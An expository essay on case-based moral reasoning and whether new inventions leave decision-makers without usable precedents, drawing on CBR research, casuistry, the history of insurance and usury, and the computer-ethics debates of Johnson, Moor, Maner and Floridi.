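# New Inventions and the Limits of Past Cases in Moral Decision-Making

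## How decisions are made from past cases, and what it means for none to fit

Case-based decision-making settles a new question by finding similar earlier questions and following or adapting their answers. Courts work this way when they cite earlier judgments, as do hospital ethics committees when they recall a patient in a similar situation, and some computer programs work almost entirely this way. In this field, a case is a record of a situation and what someone decided in it, often with the reason or the result, and the stored collection is called the case base. The method suits subjects whose principles people understand poorly, because a case records what happened even when nobody can state the rule behind it. It is weakest in unfamiliar situations. A discovery or an invention may create a situation unlike anything in the case base, and whoever must decide then has to ask whether the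 old cases are still useful.

### The case-based cycle

The standard description of the method comes from artificial intelligence. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided it into four steps: retrieve the most similar case or cases, reuse what they contain to propose a solution, revise the proposal after testing it, and retain whatever may help later.

Northwestern University's *Case-based Reasoning (CBR)* describes CHEF, a program by Kris Hammond that had to create a recipe for a chicken and broccoli stir-fry. It retrieved a recipe for beef and green peppers and swapped the main ingredients. Because the swap alone wasn't enough, CHEF also added a step for boning the chicken and lengthened the cooking time, since broccoli is denser than green pepper. After the adapted recipe is tried, the program stores a success for reuse and a failure with a note on what to watch for.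 The facts about bones and density had to come from outside the beef recipe. Aamodt and Plaza write that general knowledge usually supports the case-based reasoning cycle, though the support ranges from very strong to none.

The answer to a moral or legal question is usually a classification (permitted or forbidden, liable or not), whereas CHEF had to produce a plan. David Leake, in *CBR in Context* (1996), calls this interpretive case-based reasoning and gives the example of a tax lawyer who wants a "home office" deduction for a client. The lawyer cites similar cases in which the deduction succeeded and argues that they are more relevant than the cases in which it failed.

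People reasoned this way long before anyone programmed it. Casuistry, which Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived in the 1980s, compares a hard moral case with clear ones instead of deducing a verdict from a theory. The *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) lists it among the philosophical approaches related to case-based reasoning. A common-law judge looks for a precedent, a past case that guides or constrains the present one, and asks whether its facts are the same in all relevant respects. The judge then either follows the precedent or distinguishes it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Either way, the new ruling joins the stock of past cases. The law also imposes a constraint that the computer model lacks. A common-law court may have to follow an earlier decision that it thinks mistaken, whereas a person reasoning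 privately is free to think again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains.

The cycle has also lasted longer than the first programs that used it. *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) lists the same four steps as background to its work on how language models use software tools.

### Two assumptions about the world

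Leake opens his chapter with a two-year-old whose father asks which way to turn at a crossing. The child picks yesterday's route to the supermarket and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." The answer is a good one if similar problems have similar solutions (the road still leads to the doughnuts) and new problems resemble earlier ones (it is the same crossing). Leake and Wilson (1999) named these conditions problem-solution regularity and problem-distribution regularity, and pointed out that either can fail when users, tasks or surroundings change.

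Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, set out how to measure both. The measurement needs two distances. PDist(p, c) is the distance between a new problem p and a stored case c according to the system's similarity measure, the rule by which it judges how alike two situations are. RDist(p, c) is how far the solution in c really lies from the solution that p needs, as an outside evaluator would judge it. For each problem, let N be the set of stored cases that are nearest by PDist, and let U be the set of cases whose RDist comes within a tolerance ε of the lowest RDist in the case base. The system's precision on that problem is the share of N that also belongs to U:

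precision(p) = |N ∩ U| / |N|

Problem-solution regularity is the average precision over a run of problems. Problem-distribution regularity is the fraction of those problems that have at least one stored case within a chosen PDist.

An invention can upset either condition without affecting the other. Wilson gives the example of a program that advises scientists on methods for large computations. If a scientist buys a computer with new hardware, some of the stored advice becomes obsolete although the problems have not changed, and problem-solution regularity has failed. If the scientist keeps the old machine but turns to a new class of problems, the stored advice still works for the old class, but the case base may contain nothing near the new one. Both failures can also occur in moral cases. A photograph of a crowded street looks the same before and after the arrival of face-recognition software,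 so old verdicts on street photography will come up as readily as before, but the software can now identify everyone in it. A committee that must decide whether a widow may commission a chatbot built from her husband's private messages can still trust all its old verdicts about medical confidentiality and yet find none of them close to the new case.

Wilson's definitions do not detect when no stored case fits a new invention. The set U contains the best of the stored cases, however bad they are, and PDist is the system's own estimate of closeness. Suppose every stored case would give the wrong answer about a new device, and the least bad one resembles it. The system would retrieve that case, get full marks on both measures, and decide wrongly. Only an absolute limit on RDist would reveal the error, but a system rarely has RDist when it must decide. If it did, as Wilson remarks, it could always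 retrieve perfectly.

Storing new cases gradually reduces some of this problem. Wilson tested this with a program that predicted tuition fees from the records of 1,302 colleges, with fees that rose each year by a simulated rate of inflation. In a representative fifteen-year run, the program's average error was 18 per cent without any learning. Storing each new case reduced the error to 17 per cent when the queries were about random colleges, and to 13 per cent when they clustered on similar colleges. A rule that corrected old fees for the trend had an error of 14 per cent on both kinds of query. Questions about an invention probably do cluster, so a case base should improve fairly quickly after the first few. But the first question has no earlier cases about the invention to draw on, and correcting for a trend requires steady change, which most inventions do not bring.

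### Functional equivalents and lookalikes

A past case can guide a decision about a new situation without resembling it. A functional equivalent is a past case in which different things played the same morally relevant roles, so its verdict also applies to the new situation. An unprecedented situation is one with no functional equivalent in the case base. The psychology of analogy also uses the idea of a role. People who draw an analogy match similar relations and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, pair objects by their roles in the structure that the two situations share.

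Two cases can look nearly identical and still fail this test. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, take a pair from an earlier psychological experiment in which a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one version, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, somebody could throw one guest onto the bomb. The setting and the number of deaths are the same, but participants generally accepted the first act and rejected the second. A common explanation, which Blass and Forbus adopt while noting that it has critics, is that the guest on the patio dies as a side effect of the rescue, whereas the guest thrown onto the bomb is used as the means of rescue.

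The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two cases from English law that match without looking alike. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair work caused a lift to collapse. The lift corresponds to the bottle, and the repair firm to the manufacturer. A crane looks far more like a lift than a bottle does, but the principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to inspect the crane and even knew of its defects.

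A shared structure is not enough either. The same encyclopedia entry borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical laws as "is congruent with" among line segments, yet we can't learn where to find congruent lines from the flocking habits of swans. The matching roles have to be relevant to the question, and there is no general rule for identifying which ones are.

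People are more easily reminded of past cases that resemble a new one on the surface than of cases that share its underlying structure. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes an experiment in which thirty students read a set of stories and, about a week later, read a second set and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one original story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her and missed, and he promises to leave hawks alone. Its lookalike had an eagle, a sportsman and a different plot, while its analogue had a country that wins peace by selling computers to a hostile neighbour. Students recalled the original 78 per cent of the time after reading a lookalike and 44 per cent after an analogue. Yet when they rated how well one story would support conclusions about the other, they gave analogues 4.40 out of 5 and lookalikes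 2.80. The instructions had warned them against superficial resemblance, which may have affected the ratings, but the pattern held across the whole series of experiments, including those without the warning. Failing to remember a similar case is therefore weak evidence that no past case fits a new invention. A vivid reminder is also weak evidence that one does, since it may be a false match, a stored case that seems to fit but differs in a way that matters.

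It is harder to decide how broadly to describe a case. The bottle of ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could cause injury if made carelessly. Only the last description also covers the lift. A reader who describes the bottle only as a beverage will therefore find no counterpart for lifts. A description as broad as "thing that affects people" would provide a counterpart for any invention, but the resemblance would not be enough to decide anything.

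### Degrees of novelty

Some inventions disturb more of the case base than others. For example, a residents' committee might keep records of its rulings on privacy between neighbours. If someone complains about a new model of telescope, the committee can reuse its ruling on the old telescope almost unchanged, because the new complaint is of a kind it already knows.

A drone with a camera combines known features in a new way. The committee has let aircraft pass overhead and has forbidden peering over fences, so each feature is already a factor, something that counts for or against a verdict. But the committee has no past case in which the two factors conflicted.

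The next case involves a device that detects people through a wall by the way their bodies disturb radio signals. The committee's complaint form asks whether the neighbour could see in, and has no place to record this new feature. The same problem is stricter in programs. Wilson notes that the vocabulary for describing cases is often fixed, and gives the example of a property file that records bedrooms, bathrooms, area and price. Two houses that match on all four are at distance zero, even if one has a damaged roof. Some systems ignore a feature they do not recognise. PROTOS, a classification program that Aamodt and Plaza discuss, instead prompts its user to explain how the unknown feature relates to what it already has, so a person has to supply the connection.

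New inventions disturb past cases most deeply when they change the concepts used to describe those cases. Before egg donation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so records didn't need to specify which role "mother" referred to. Once different women can fill the two roles, every past case that depended on motherhood becomes ambiguous. The records can't resolve the ambiguity, because the same woman filled both roles in every case, and nothing shows which role was the basis for the decision.

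These degrees of novelty have no sharp boundaries, and the same invention may be more novel to some deciders than to others. A drone, for example, is a new feature to a committee whose records never mention anything overhead. *CBR in Context* describes the same range in terms of what the reasoner does, with simple reuse giving way to more creative work as novelty grows. The examples range from the child at the crossing, to commentators asking whether Bosnia would be another Vietnam, to the headline writer who asked whether Windows 95 was Microsoft's Vietnam.

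### Two standards of acting well

Whether a case-based decider can act well in such situations depends on whether acting well means reaching the right verdict or making a reasonable decision given what the decider could have known. A driver who takes yesterday's route and finds that the road closed overnight has decided reasonably but does not reach the destination. Wilson gives an example of a correct answer reached by a bad method. A program that must estimate the price of a bunch of carrots might find a light bulb in its case base that costs exactly the correct amount. The estimate would be right, but the method would still be untrustworthy.

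An answer about carrots can be checked at the shop, but a moral verdict has no such check. Blass and Forbus handled this by counting the majority judgment of the original experiment's participants as correct, while granting that such judgments depend on the norms of a culture. This is workable for a case like a bomb in a restaurant, but for an invention that few people have thought about, there may be no settled majority to consult. The right verdict, if there is one, may become clear only years later. It is easier to assess at the time whether a decision is reasonable. One can ask whether the committee searched its records properly, noticed how the invention differed from past cases, and considered deferral, which means declining to decide on the stored cases and passing the question to someone else or to a later time. But reasonableness is also a forgiving standard, because a committee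 whose form has no box for radio signals may still decide reasonably on the form it has. The fault then lies with whoever kept the form so short.

People disagree about how often an invention leaves a decision-maker without a usable past case. Some think a counterpart can always be found with enough patience and a good description of the new situation. Others think that sometimes there is none, and that searching longer then produces only false matches. A third group thinks both sides expect too much of past cases, which can be applied to new situations only with the help of principles or purposes. Similarly, CHEF could adapt the beef recipe to chicken only because it had some information about bones.

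## The view that every new situation has a counterpart among old ones

People who expect to find a counterpart for every invention point out that morality concerns people, and that inventions change tools more than people. A letter carrier, a telephone operator and the administrator of a mail server use very different equipment, but each handles other people's messages and could pry into them. If cases match by the roles in them, as the ginger beer bottle matched the lift, then new equipment should not by itself leave anyone without a usable precedent.

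### New species of traditional issues

Deborah Johnson gave a careful statement of this position for computer ethics in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, an extract from the 2001 edition of her textbook. She proposed that the ethical issues around computers are new species of traditional moral issues. Each belongs to a familiar genus, such as privacy, harm, or responsibility for what one's actions cause, but has some feature that earlier members of the genus lacked, which makes the old norms hard to apply. Her main example is the ownership of software. People had argued about property for centuries, but before computers nobody could have conceived that a sequence of steps translated into ones and zeros might be worth owning. Unlike most property, software can also be copied without taking anything away from the person who already has it.

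Johnson traces such features to the instrumentation of action, meaning the physical means by which people do things. Words spoken face to face vanish unless a listener remembers them, whereas the same words in an email last until someone deletes them. A customer who buys something in a computerised shop also leaves a record, which the shop can combine with others into a profile. Sometimes the computer only makes an old practice easier, since a shop could always have written down every sale. In other cases the act was impossible before, as when a person alone in a room releases a virus that disrupts thousands of lives. Either way, people formed their moral norms when the means of action were different.

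She argues that the genus will nonetheless be familiar, because nobody could recognise a question about a new technology as an ethical question unless it connected somehow with moral notions that people already have. If creatures arrived from space who looked, walked and talked much like us but now and then behaved strangely, we would have no basis for calling the strange behaviour immoral unless it had some characteristic that our norms already cover, such as causing a human death or deceiving someone. By the time anyone brings a new device before an ethics committee, then, somebody has already connected it with an existing moral notion.

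This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't fully support the view. It guarantees that new and old situations share a notion, but the view also needs a comparable past case. Someone who sees that face-recognition software raises a question of privacy may still know of no past verdict that weighed privacy against the other factors now present. The argument also leaves out wrongs that people fail to recognise. If an invention wronged someone in a way that matched none of our notions, we would not notice, so the wrong would be missing from the issues we examined and found familiar.

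Johnson herself criticises people who extend old norms mechanically. How much privacy we think an email deserves depends on whether we compare it to a postcard, a letter or a phone call, and we have to choose the comparison before we can apply any norm. She finds the same difficulty with the cookie, a small file that a website places on a visitor's computer. Using one is like a shop asking customers for their postcode, except that the visitor has no chance to refuse. It is also like a shop filming everyone who comes in, except that the website, as Johnson describes it, can't tell who the visitor is.

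Lawmakers had a similar choice with software. They could treat a program as the expression of an idea, which copyright would cover, or as a process for changing the inside of a machine, which looks more like something to patent. They could also treat it as a series of mental steps that a person could in principle think through, which perhaps nobody should own. Johnson denies that there was a predetermined right answer. In her view, policy makers partly made software what it is by deciding how to treat it. This is a difficulty for the view that counterparts are simply there to be found, because it suggests that lawmakers helped create the likeness they then relied on.

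Johnson grants that a new species of moral problem may straddle several old categories or strain them. She still thinks the old categories will do, provided that people attend to what is new, and she sees no need for a new ethical theory. James Moor had earlier called the problem a policy vacuum, and Maner, in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, held that people have to discover new values where analogies from outside computing fail.

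### Casuistry, step by step

Placing a new case in a familiar genus does not settle the verdict. Johnson offers no procedure for reaching one, but casuists do. Albert Jonsen's *Casuistry* (1995) summarises the method of *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), which he wrote with Toulmin. They found that earlier casuists had left almost no description of how they worked, so Jonsen later wrote one. He divided the method into three parts and named them after ideas in the natural sciences: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics. Tallmon's *Casuistry* (2001), an article for an encyclopedia of rhetoric, explains each part.

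Morphology is finding the structure of the case. A case consists of circumstances grouped around a few maxims, which are short rules such as "do no harm" or "relieve suffering whenever possible". A moral dilemma arises when maxims conflict, and the casuist identifies the conflicting maxims by going through a fixed set of topics. For clinical medicine, Jonsen lists medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and context, which includes costs. Each topic leads to further questions, such as whether a patient who states a preference understands the situation and whether anyone is pressuring them.

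In one of Tallmon's examples, a man with a terminal heart condition depended on a ventilator to stay alive. The tube bothered him so much that his doctors had to sedate him heavily, and an earlier attempt to wean him off the machine had led to cardiac arrest. His wife had to choose between prolonging his life under sedation and giving him a few days in which he could talk to his family. She concluded that he would choose the few days, because in his present state he was only existing. The ventilator created the dilemma, yet Jonsen's four topics, none of which mentions machines, apply to it unchanged. This is good evidence for the view, at least in medicine, where people could draw the topics from centuries of bedside experience. A newer field may have no such list of topics.

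In taxonomy, the casuist places the case in a series of similar ones, beginning with a paradigm case whose verdict is clear and agreed. A series on homicide might begin with a vicious, unprovoked attack on an innocent person, where the prohibition on killing plainly applies. A later case might be a victim who kills the attacker in self-defence, which the prohibition allows as an exception. Jonsen's series on withdrawing life support begins with brain death, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. It continues with patients in a persistent vegetative state and then with patients whose mental capacity is merely diminished. Almost everyone agrees about the first case, and disagreement grows further along the series. The casuist judges a new case by its distance from the paradigm and by the circumstances that separate the two.

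Kinetics is about how certainty passes along the series of cases. Tallmon reports that Jonsen compares this to a moving billiard ball setting a stationary one rolling. A firm verdict on the paradigm gives some support to verdicts on the cases near it. Jonsen also allows that the series can change when unprecedented circumstances make a marginal case a paradigm for later ones.

James Keenan, in *The Return of Casuistry* (1996), discusses a case that might illustrate this view. Simon, who is 29 and has recently tested positive for HIV, applies to join a religious order. An ordinary medical examination looks for present illness, but this test warns of an illness that may appear ten or even fifteen years later. Keenan compares the application with two clearer cases. A religious order may require candidates to have a thorough physical examination, because it needs people who can work. But the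 president of a small, poor school district may not test applicants for teaching posts to screen out those with HIV, even to protect the district's scarce resources. Simon's case resembles the first because the order will train him for years and may later have to nurse him, but it also resembles the second because the order's committee would be rejecting him for a test result alone.

The comparison rules out automatic rejection but does not settle whether the order should admit him. It also gives the committee questions to answer, including when he contracted the virus, how much training he still needs and what care the order could afford. Keenan suggests that if the answers were favourable and the order admitted him, his case could become the paradigm for candidates with other chronic conditions or disabilities.

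Neither of the clearer cases is a functional equivalent of Simon's, since neither verdict simply carries over, but the committee has learned a good deal from them. This suggests a more modest and more defensible version of the view, that every new situation lies somewhere between old ones, near enough for a comparison to show what matters. Much then depends on which old ones a committee picks. Keenan acknowledges that the choice of paradigms steers the deliberation, and his safeguard is that casuists now choose them in public, where others can dispute the choice.

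### Insurance and other novelties of the sixteenth century

Kari Coleman (2007), in *Casuistry and computer ethics*, argued that casuistry describes the reasoning of computer ethicists more accurately than other accounts do. She also argued that the method suits computer technology for the same reasons that it served casuists well in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when society, trade and religion were all changing radically.

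Marine insurance is a fair test of the historical claim. According to Keenan, Pope Gregory IX issued a decree in 1237 that people understood for centuries as forbidding it. By the early sixteenth century, with expeditions leaving for America and Asia, such a ban had become unthinkable, and merchants asked John Mair and other scholars at the University of Paris for a new decision. The scholars compared an insurer, who guarantees the value of a cargo, with a ship's captain, who secures its arrival and whose business was already respectable. They found that the two cases matched, and so they distinguished insurance from usury, the sin of profiting from a loan, and justified it morally.

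Moralists used the same approach in religious conflicts. Catholic priests in Elizabethan England needed to know whether they could lie about who they were. Writers advising them looked for a distinction between lying and pretence, and found a supporting case in the Gospel story where the risen Christ acts as though he means to walk past Emmaus. Keenan adds that Catholic moralists of later centuries, who normally deduced their verdicts from principles, returned to comparing cases when they faced something new, such as organ transplants.

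The casuists greatly changed economic morality. Noonan (1966), in *Authority, Usury and Contraception*, writes that the old rule against usury was strongest in about 1450. Theologians then modified it so thoroughly that by the seventeenth century it could accommodate almost every modern credit transaction.

But people did not rely only on comparison with old cases. According to Lobo-Guerrero's *Making uncertainty fungible*, the Dominican theologian Domingo de Soto defended insurance by its effects, arguing that it served the common good because it let merchants start businesses that the dangers of long voyages would otherwise have deterred. Lawyers trained in Roman law struggled to find any basis for insurance in their sources. *The Barratry of the Shipmaster in Early Modern Law*, a study of fraud by ships' captains, describes courts adapting remedies that earlier lawyers had devised for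 very different situations, and calls this a creative process.

Whether the casuists' answers were good is also disputed. Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* (1656) accused the Jesuits of excusing nearly anything. He blamed probabilism, the doctrine that a person may act on an opinion supported by solid arguments and respected authors, even when the opposite opinion is more probable. Jonsen replies that Pascal took cases out of context and refuted only a lax casuistry that the Jesuits themselves condemned. The historian M. W. F. Stone calls Jonsen and Toulmin's account of casuistry controversial, partly because they avoid probabilism and accept too much of Pascal's critique.

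The triple contract shows why people worried. It combined a partnership, an insurance contract and a sale so that an investor received a fixed yearly return, much as a lender would, without formally making a loan. A casuist could defend each part as an accepted kind of contract, even though the whole achieved what the ban on usury was meant to prevent. The Jesuits disagreed among themselves about such matters, and Vismara (2007) describes long disputes between the probabilists and stricter theologians.

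The period supports Coleman's claim that casuists could answer new questions, but it is weaker evidence that they answered them well, and even weaker evidence that their method can work quickly. By Noonan's dates, theologians took about a century and a half to rework the rule on usury, while a hospital with a new device may have to decide within a week.

### How broadly to describe a case

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that any invention has a counterpart if described broadly enough, so finding one proves nothing. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, agrees that counting similarities is pointless, because shared features, however many, give no reason to apply the verdict on one situation to another unless they are morally relevant.

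One way to find a useful description of a new situation is to describe it so exactly that no past case fits, then drop details one at a time until some do. If one keeps dropping details, cases with opposite verdicts will fit too. The description can support an answer only when at least one past case fits it and all the cases that fit have the same verdict.

Mair's comparison does well on this test. The description "takes money because of the danger at sea" is too broad. It fits the captain, but it also fits a lender who charged extra to finance a risky voyage, and Gregory's decree may have been meant chiefly to condemn such loans. Adding "without lending anything" excludes the lender and keeps both the captain and the insurer. The added detail isn't arbitrary, since profit from a loan was what made usury a sin. An opponent could still have objected that a captain earns his fee by sailing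 the ship, while an insurer stays at home.

Email is a harder case. Suppose the question is whether the company that carries an email may read it. "A message" is too broad a description, because it covers both a postcard, which a postman can hardly avoid reading, and a sealed letter, which he may not open. There are two obvious ways to narrow it. The carrier's computers can read an ordinary email, so it could be described as "a message left open to the carrier", which fits only the postcard. But most senders expect privacy, so it could also be described as "a message that the sender expects to stay private", which fits only the letter. Both descriptions fall within the useful range, yet they lead to opposite answers. Agreement among the matching cases is therefore necessary but not enough, because someone also has to show that the chosen feature is the one that matters.

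Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, two philosophers on whose work Paulo builds, describe how people can test whether a difference between two cases matters morally. Their model applies to Peter Singer's well-known comparison of a passer-by who lets a child drown in a pond to save a new suit with a person who buys luxuries while children starve abroad. Someone might reply that the cases differ because many other people could help the starving child. To test this reply, one can imagine other people standing round the pond doing nothing, and ask whether the passer-by's duty is any weaker. Singer argues that it is not, so the difference is irrelevant. One could do the same for email by imagining a country where all envelopes are transparent and everybody still expects postmen to look away. If reading the letters there still seems wrong, then how easily a message can be read is not what matters,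 and the letter is a better counterpart to email than the postcard.

Such a test works only if a person's reaction to the imagined case is reliable, but the reaction to an unfamiliar invention may come from whichever counterpart the person thought of first. Paulo accepts that a casuist must already have some idea of what is morally relevant before describing a case, a difficulty the bioethicist John Arras raised earlier.

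The test can also leave more than one answer. In egg donation, every past mother is a counterpart of both the donor and the woman who gives birth, so the problem is too many counterparts rather than a lack of them.

### Whether casuistry is too conservative

Another objection is that people who always begin from settled verdicts will repeat any mistakes in those verdicts. Johnson raises this objection to extending old norms mechanically, which she thinks presumes that the world is already morally ideal. Many early computer users saw that everyone could have a copy of a program without any loss to its owner, and hoped for an arrangement unlike ordinary property. A lawmaker who only extends existing property law will never consider that possibility. Johnson recommends asking what worked and what failed in the old field before copying its policies, for example when using the history of the telephone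 to plan universal access to the internet.

Paulo bases a reply on the common law. A common-law judgment decides the result for the parties and also rules on a legal question, and later courts take guidance from the ruling. Paulo thinks that a paradigm case similarly supplies a tentative rule. Common-law judges can follow such rulings faithfully without having to apply them in every new case, because they can distinguish a precedent or, if they have the authority, overrule it.

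Paulo takes two constraints on distinguishing from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old rule with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the old case. If the old rule was "when A and B, then V", the new one is "when A, B and C, then V", where C was true of the old case and is false of the new one. Suppose a postman once opened a letter, and the verdict against him rested on the rule that carriers may not examine private messages. An email company now runs a program that scans every message for viruses and shows the contents to nobody. The company could propose a narrower rule, that carriers may not examine private messages in a way that lets a person learn what is in them. The postman's act still breaks this rule, but the virus scan does not. Jonsen and Toulmin asked for "openness to novelty" while insisting that old principles remain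 trustworthy, and Paulo believes distinguishing captures how a casuist can have both.

This answers part of the charge, because a casuist who can distinguish cases does not have to force an invention under an old rule. But distinguishing only narrows a rule, and Raz's second constraint preserves the original verdict on the paradigm case. If that verdict was unjust, it will stand however many exceptions later casuists add.

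Overruling goes further, because the court declares a precedent wrong and stops following it. Casuists could treat a paradigm the same way, but they have no supreme court, and it is unclear who could overrule a verdict that most people still accept. The history of usury suggests that they can sometimes manage without such a court. The theologians who reworked the rule kept condemning usury but added distinctions until the rule forbade very little.

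## The view that some inventions have no usable counterpart

The theologians who reworked the rule on usury always knew which rule was at issue, and argued about whether a particular profit came from a loan. People who think some inventions have no usable counterpart point to situations where nobody can yet tell which old rule is at issue, so there is nothing definite to extend or distinguish.

### Policy vacuums and conceptual muddles

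In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor argues that new machines give people new capabilities and therefore new choices. People often have no policy for those choices, or only one that seems inadequate, which Moor calls a policy vacuum. An improved can opener still only opens cans, but a computer can carry out any activity that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them, so Moor expected computers to create a great many policy vacuums.

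Moor thinks a policy vacuum is often hard to fill because people are in a conceptual muddle about what the policy would cover. His example is the choice, which Johnson later discussed, between treating a program as an expression and treating it as a process. Like her, he thinks the choice partly determines what the facts are. Suppose a programmer rewrites a rival's program line by line in another programming language. If a program is an expression, there are now two programs, since no line of one matches a line of the other, but if it is a process, there may be only one. People therefore have to decide whether the programmer copied anything before they can apply an old verdict on copying.

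Moor thought some cases involving computers were straightforward, such as the theft of computers from an office, which is ordinary burglary. He expected harder questions once computers had become part of an institution. At first, people ask how well computers count votes. But in 1984 American television networks announced the winner of the presidential election while people were still voting in more than half the states, and Moor thought the question had become what a fair election is. Old disputes about miscounted ballots would not help much with that question, but there may have been a better counterpart. Until the 1840s, American states chose their presidential electors on different days, so voters in the later states could already know some of the results. People may sometimes believe they have no usable precedent because they have searched only the records of the most obvious kind of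 dispute.

### Maner's test for a unique problem

Walter Maner wanted a firmer basis for computer ethics than policy vacuums, which he regarded as temporary. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a revision of a 1996 article, he looked for ethical problems unique to computing. By his definition, such a problem essentially involves computer technology, exploits some property that only this technology has, and would not have arisen without it. For some examples, he claims only that the problem would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form.

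To show that a problem meets these conditions, he argues that it has no satisfactory analogy outside computing. A satisfactory analogy involves a machine other than a computer and lets people readily transfer their moral intuitions from the old case to the new one.

On 19 September 1989, a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., broke down. It stored the date as the number of days since 1 January 1900, in a unit of memory that could hold numbers only up to 32,767, and that morning the count reached 32,768. Staff had to work by hand for a long time. The nearest analogue Maner can find is a car's odometer, which returns to zero after 99,999.9 kilometres. He rejects it because the car keeps running when the odometer overflows. The analogy would be satisfactory only if the engine, brakes and wheels all stopped working at that moment.

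Another example is a programmer who steals half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts. The programmer gets $6,000 a year, but each customer loses only six cents. The scheme is profitable because a computer can move half a cent for far less than half a cent. Maner calls this stealing without taking anything, or at least anything the victims would care about.

Maner's best-known example is software copying. A copy is as good as the original, and the owner still has the original. Maner considers the photocopier as an analogue but rejects it because photocopies are imperfect and get worse with each generation of copying.

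### Analogies that do not involve machines

Maner's definition requires a counterpart to involve a machine, which excludes most of the comparisons a casuist would try. For example, scholars in Paris compared a marine insurer with a ship's captain, and neither is a machine. A functional equivalent need not involve a machine either. A fairer test would drop that requirement and keep the requirement that intuitions transfer readily.

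The hospital's breakdown fails this test. If a mason builds a hospital on an arch whose keystone he knows will crumble, he is to blame when the building falls on the patients. An arch, like the computer system, can fail completely because of one small part. The ginger beer ruling on careless manufacture would also be a usable counterpart. Maner could reply that software is much harder to check than an arch. He calculates that a routine accepting a name, an address and a telephone number would need about 10<sup>66</sup> tests to cover every possible input. But a drug company can't test a medicine on every future patient either, and people already judge it by whether it took reasonable care. In any case, anybody who knew the design could have predicted the exact day the hospital's system would fail.

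The half-cent theft also has a usable counterpart in coin clipping. For centuries people cut slivers of silver from the edges of coins, taking too little from each for most holders to notice, and English law long treated this as treason. Moor discusses a scheme nearly identical to the half-cent theft, in which a programmer collects the fractions of a cent left over when a bank rounds off interest. He calls it an ordinary case of stealing and focuses on how to detect and prevent it. Cheap computing has made tiny thefts profitable, which is a new problem for auditors but no reason to doubt that the programmer is stealing.

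Software copying is harder to dismiss. It has an analogue that meets even Maner's requirement of a machine, since a pirate publisher's printing press can reproduce every word of a novel while the author keeps the manuscript. But a pirate publisher is a trader with equipment and customers, whereas anyone with a computer can copy a program for a friend at almost no cost. That is more like reciting a poem from memory, which few people would call theft. The copied program resembles the pirated novel in what the owner may lose, but it resembles the recited poem in how casually people pass it on. Software copying therefore has counterparts, but they support opposite verdicts, and someone has to decide which resemblance matters. Moor's idea of a conceptual muddle describes this situation better than Maner's idea of uniqueness.

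A more general difficulty with Maner's test is that a problem can have a unique cause without being morally unique. Murders made possible by a new poison, for example, are still murders. *Foundational issues in information ethics* separates several meanings of the claim that computer ethics is unique. One is that some acts involving computers have ethical qualities that no other acts have. This is hard to believe, because existing concepts, such as obligatory and permissible, are supposed to cover every ethical quality an act can have. Maner's examples do not show otherwise. But concepts that cover every act don't guarantee a useful precedent. We can be certain that copying a program is either permissible or not without having a past case we can use to decide which.

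### Five positions on computer ethics

The disagreement between Maner and Johnson is part of a wider debate about whether computer ethics needs foundations of its own. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, identify five positions:

| Position | What it holds |
|---|---|
| No resolution | The problems are unsolvable dilemmas, and computer ethics has no foundation. |
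| Professional | Computer ethics is a professional ethics for people who work with computers. |
| Radical | The problems are unique and need a completely new approach. Maner belongs here. |
| Conservative | The problems are new species of old ones, and existing theories can handle them. Johnson belongs here. |
| Innovative | The problems are not wholly unique, but they show the limits of existing theories and call for a new one. This is Floridi and Sanders's own position. |

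Critics of the radicals say that none of Maner's examples is uncontroversially unique, and that it would be surprising if any important moral problem belonged to a single field and had no connection with the rest of ethics. Even a unique topic would not need a unique discipline to study it.

Their objection to Johnson more seriously weakens the hope of finding a counterpart for every invention. A new species can differ so much from its ancestors that knowing its genus is little help, and the species metaphor doesn't show when this has happened.

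Floridi and Sanders also reject one argument for the no-resolution position. Donn Parker, a researcher on computer crime, asked people to vote on scenarios and concluded from their conflicting answers that there was no such thing as computer ethics. Floridi and Sanders reply that one might as well poll the supporters at a cricket match and conclude that neither side will win. Similarly, disagreement about which precedent fits a new invention is poor evidence that none does.

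Their own theory, information ethics, gives every entity some minimal moral claim because every entity is a body of information. Damaging information is therefore a kind of evil, even when no living thing suffers. They admit that the theory is not immediately useful for solving specific problems. A committee with no precedent to follow could use it to conclude that deleting an archive matters morally, but not to decide whether to delete one.

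### Jonas on the reach of human action

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) made a broader claim about modern technology as a whole. He thought it had opened up a dimension of ethics for which the old standards contained no precedent, and had not just added new "case material" for the old rules.

In his account, earlier ethics rested on four assumptions. People's treatment of the non-human world was morally neutral, except in medicine. Morality concerned dealings between human beings. Human nature was constant, and nobody could redesign it. And the good or harm an act did was close to it in time and place, so witnesses could judge it on the spot. "Love thy neighbour as thyself", for example, presupposes a neighbour who is alive now and within reach.

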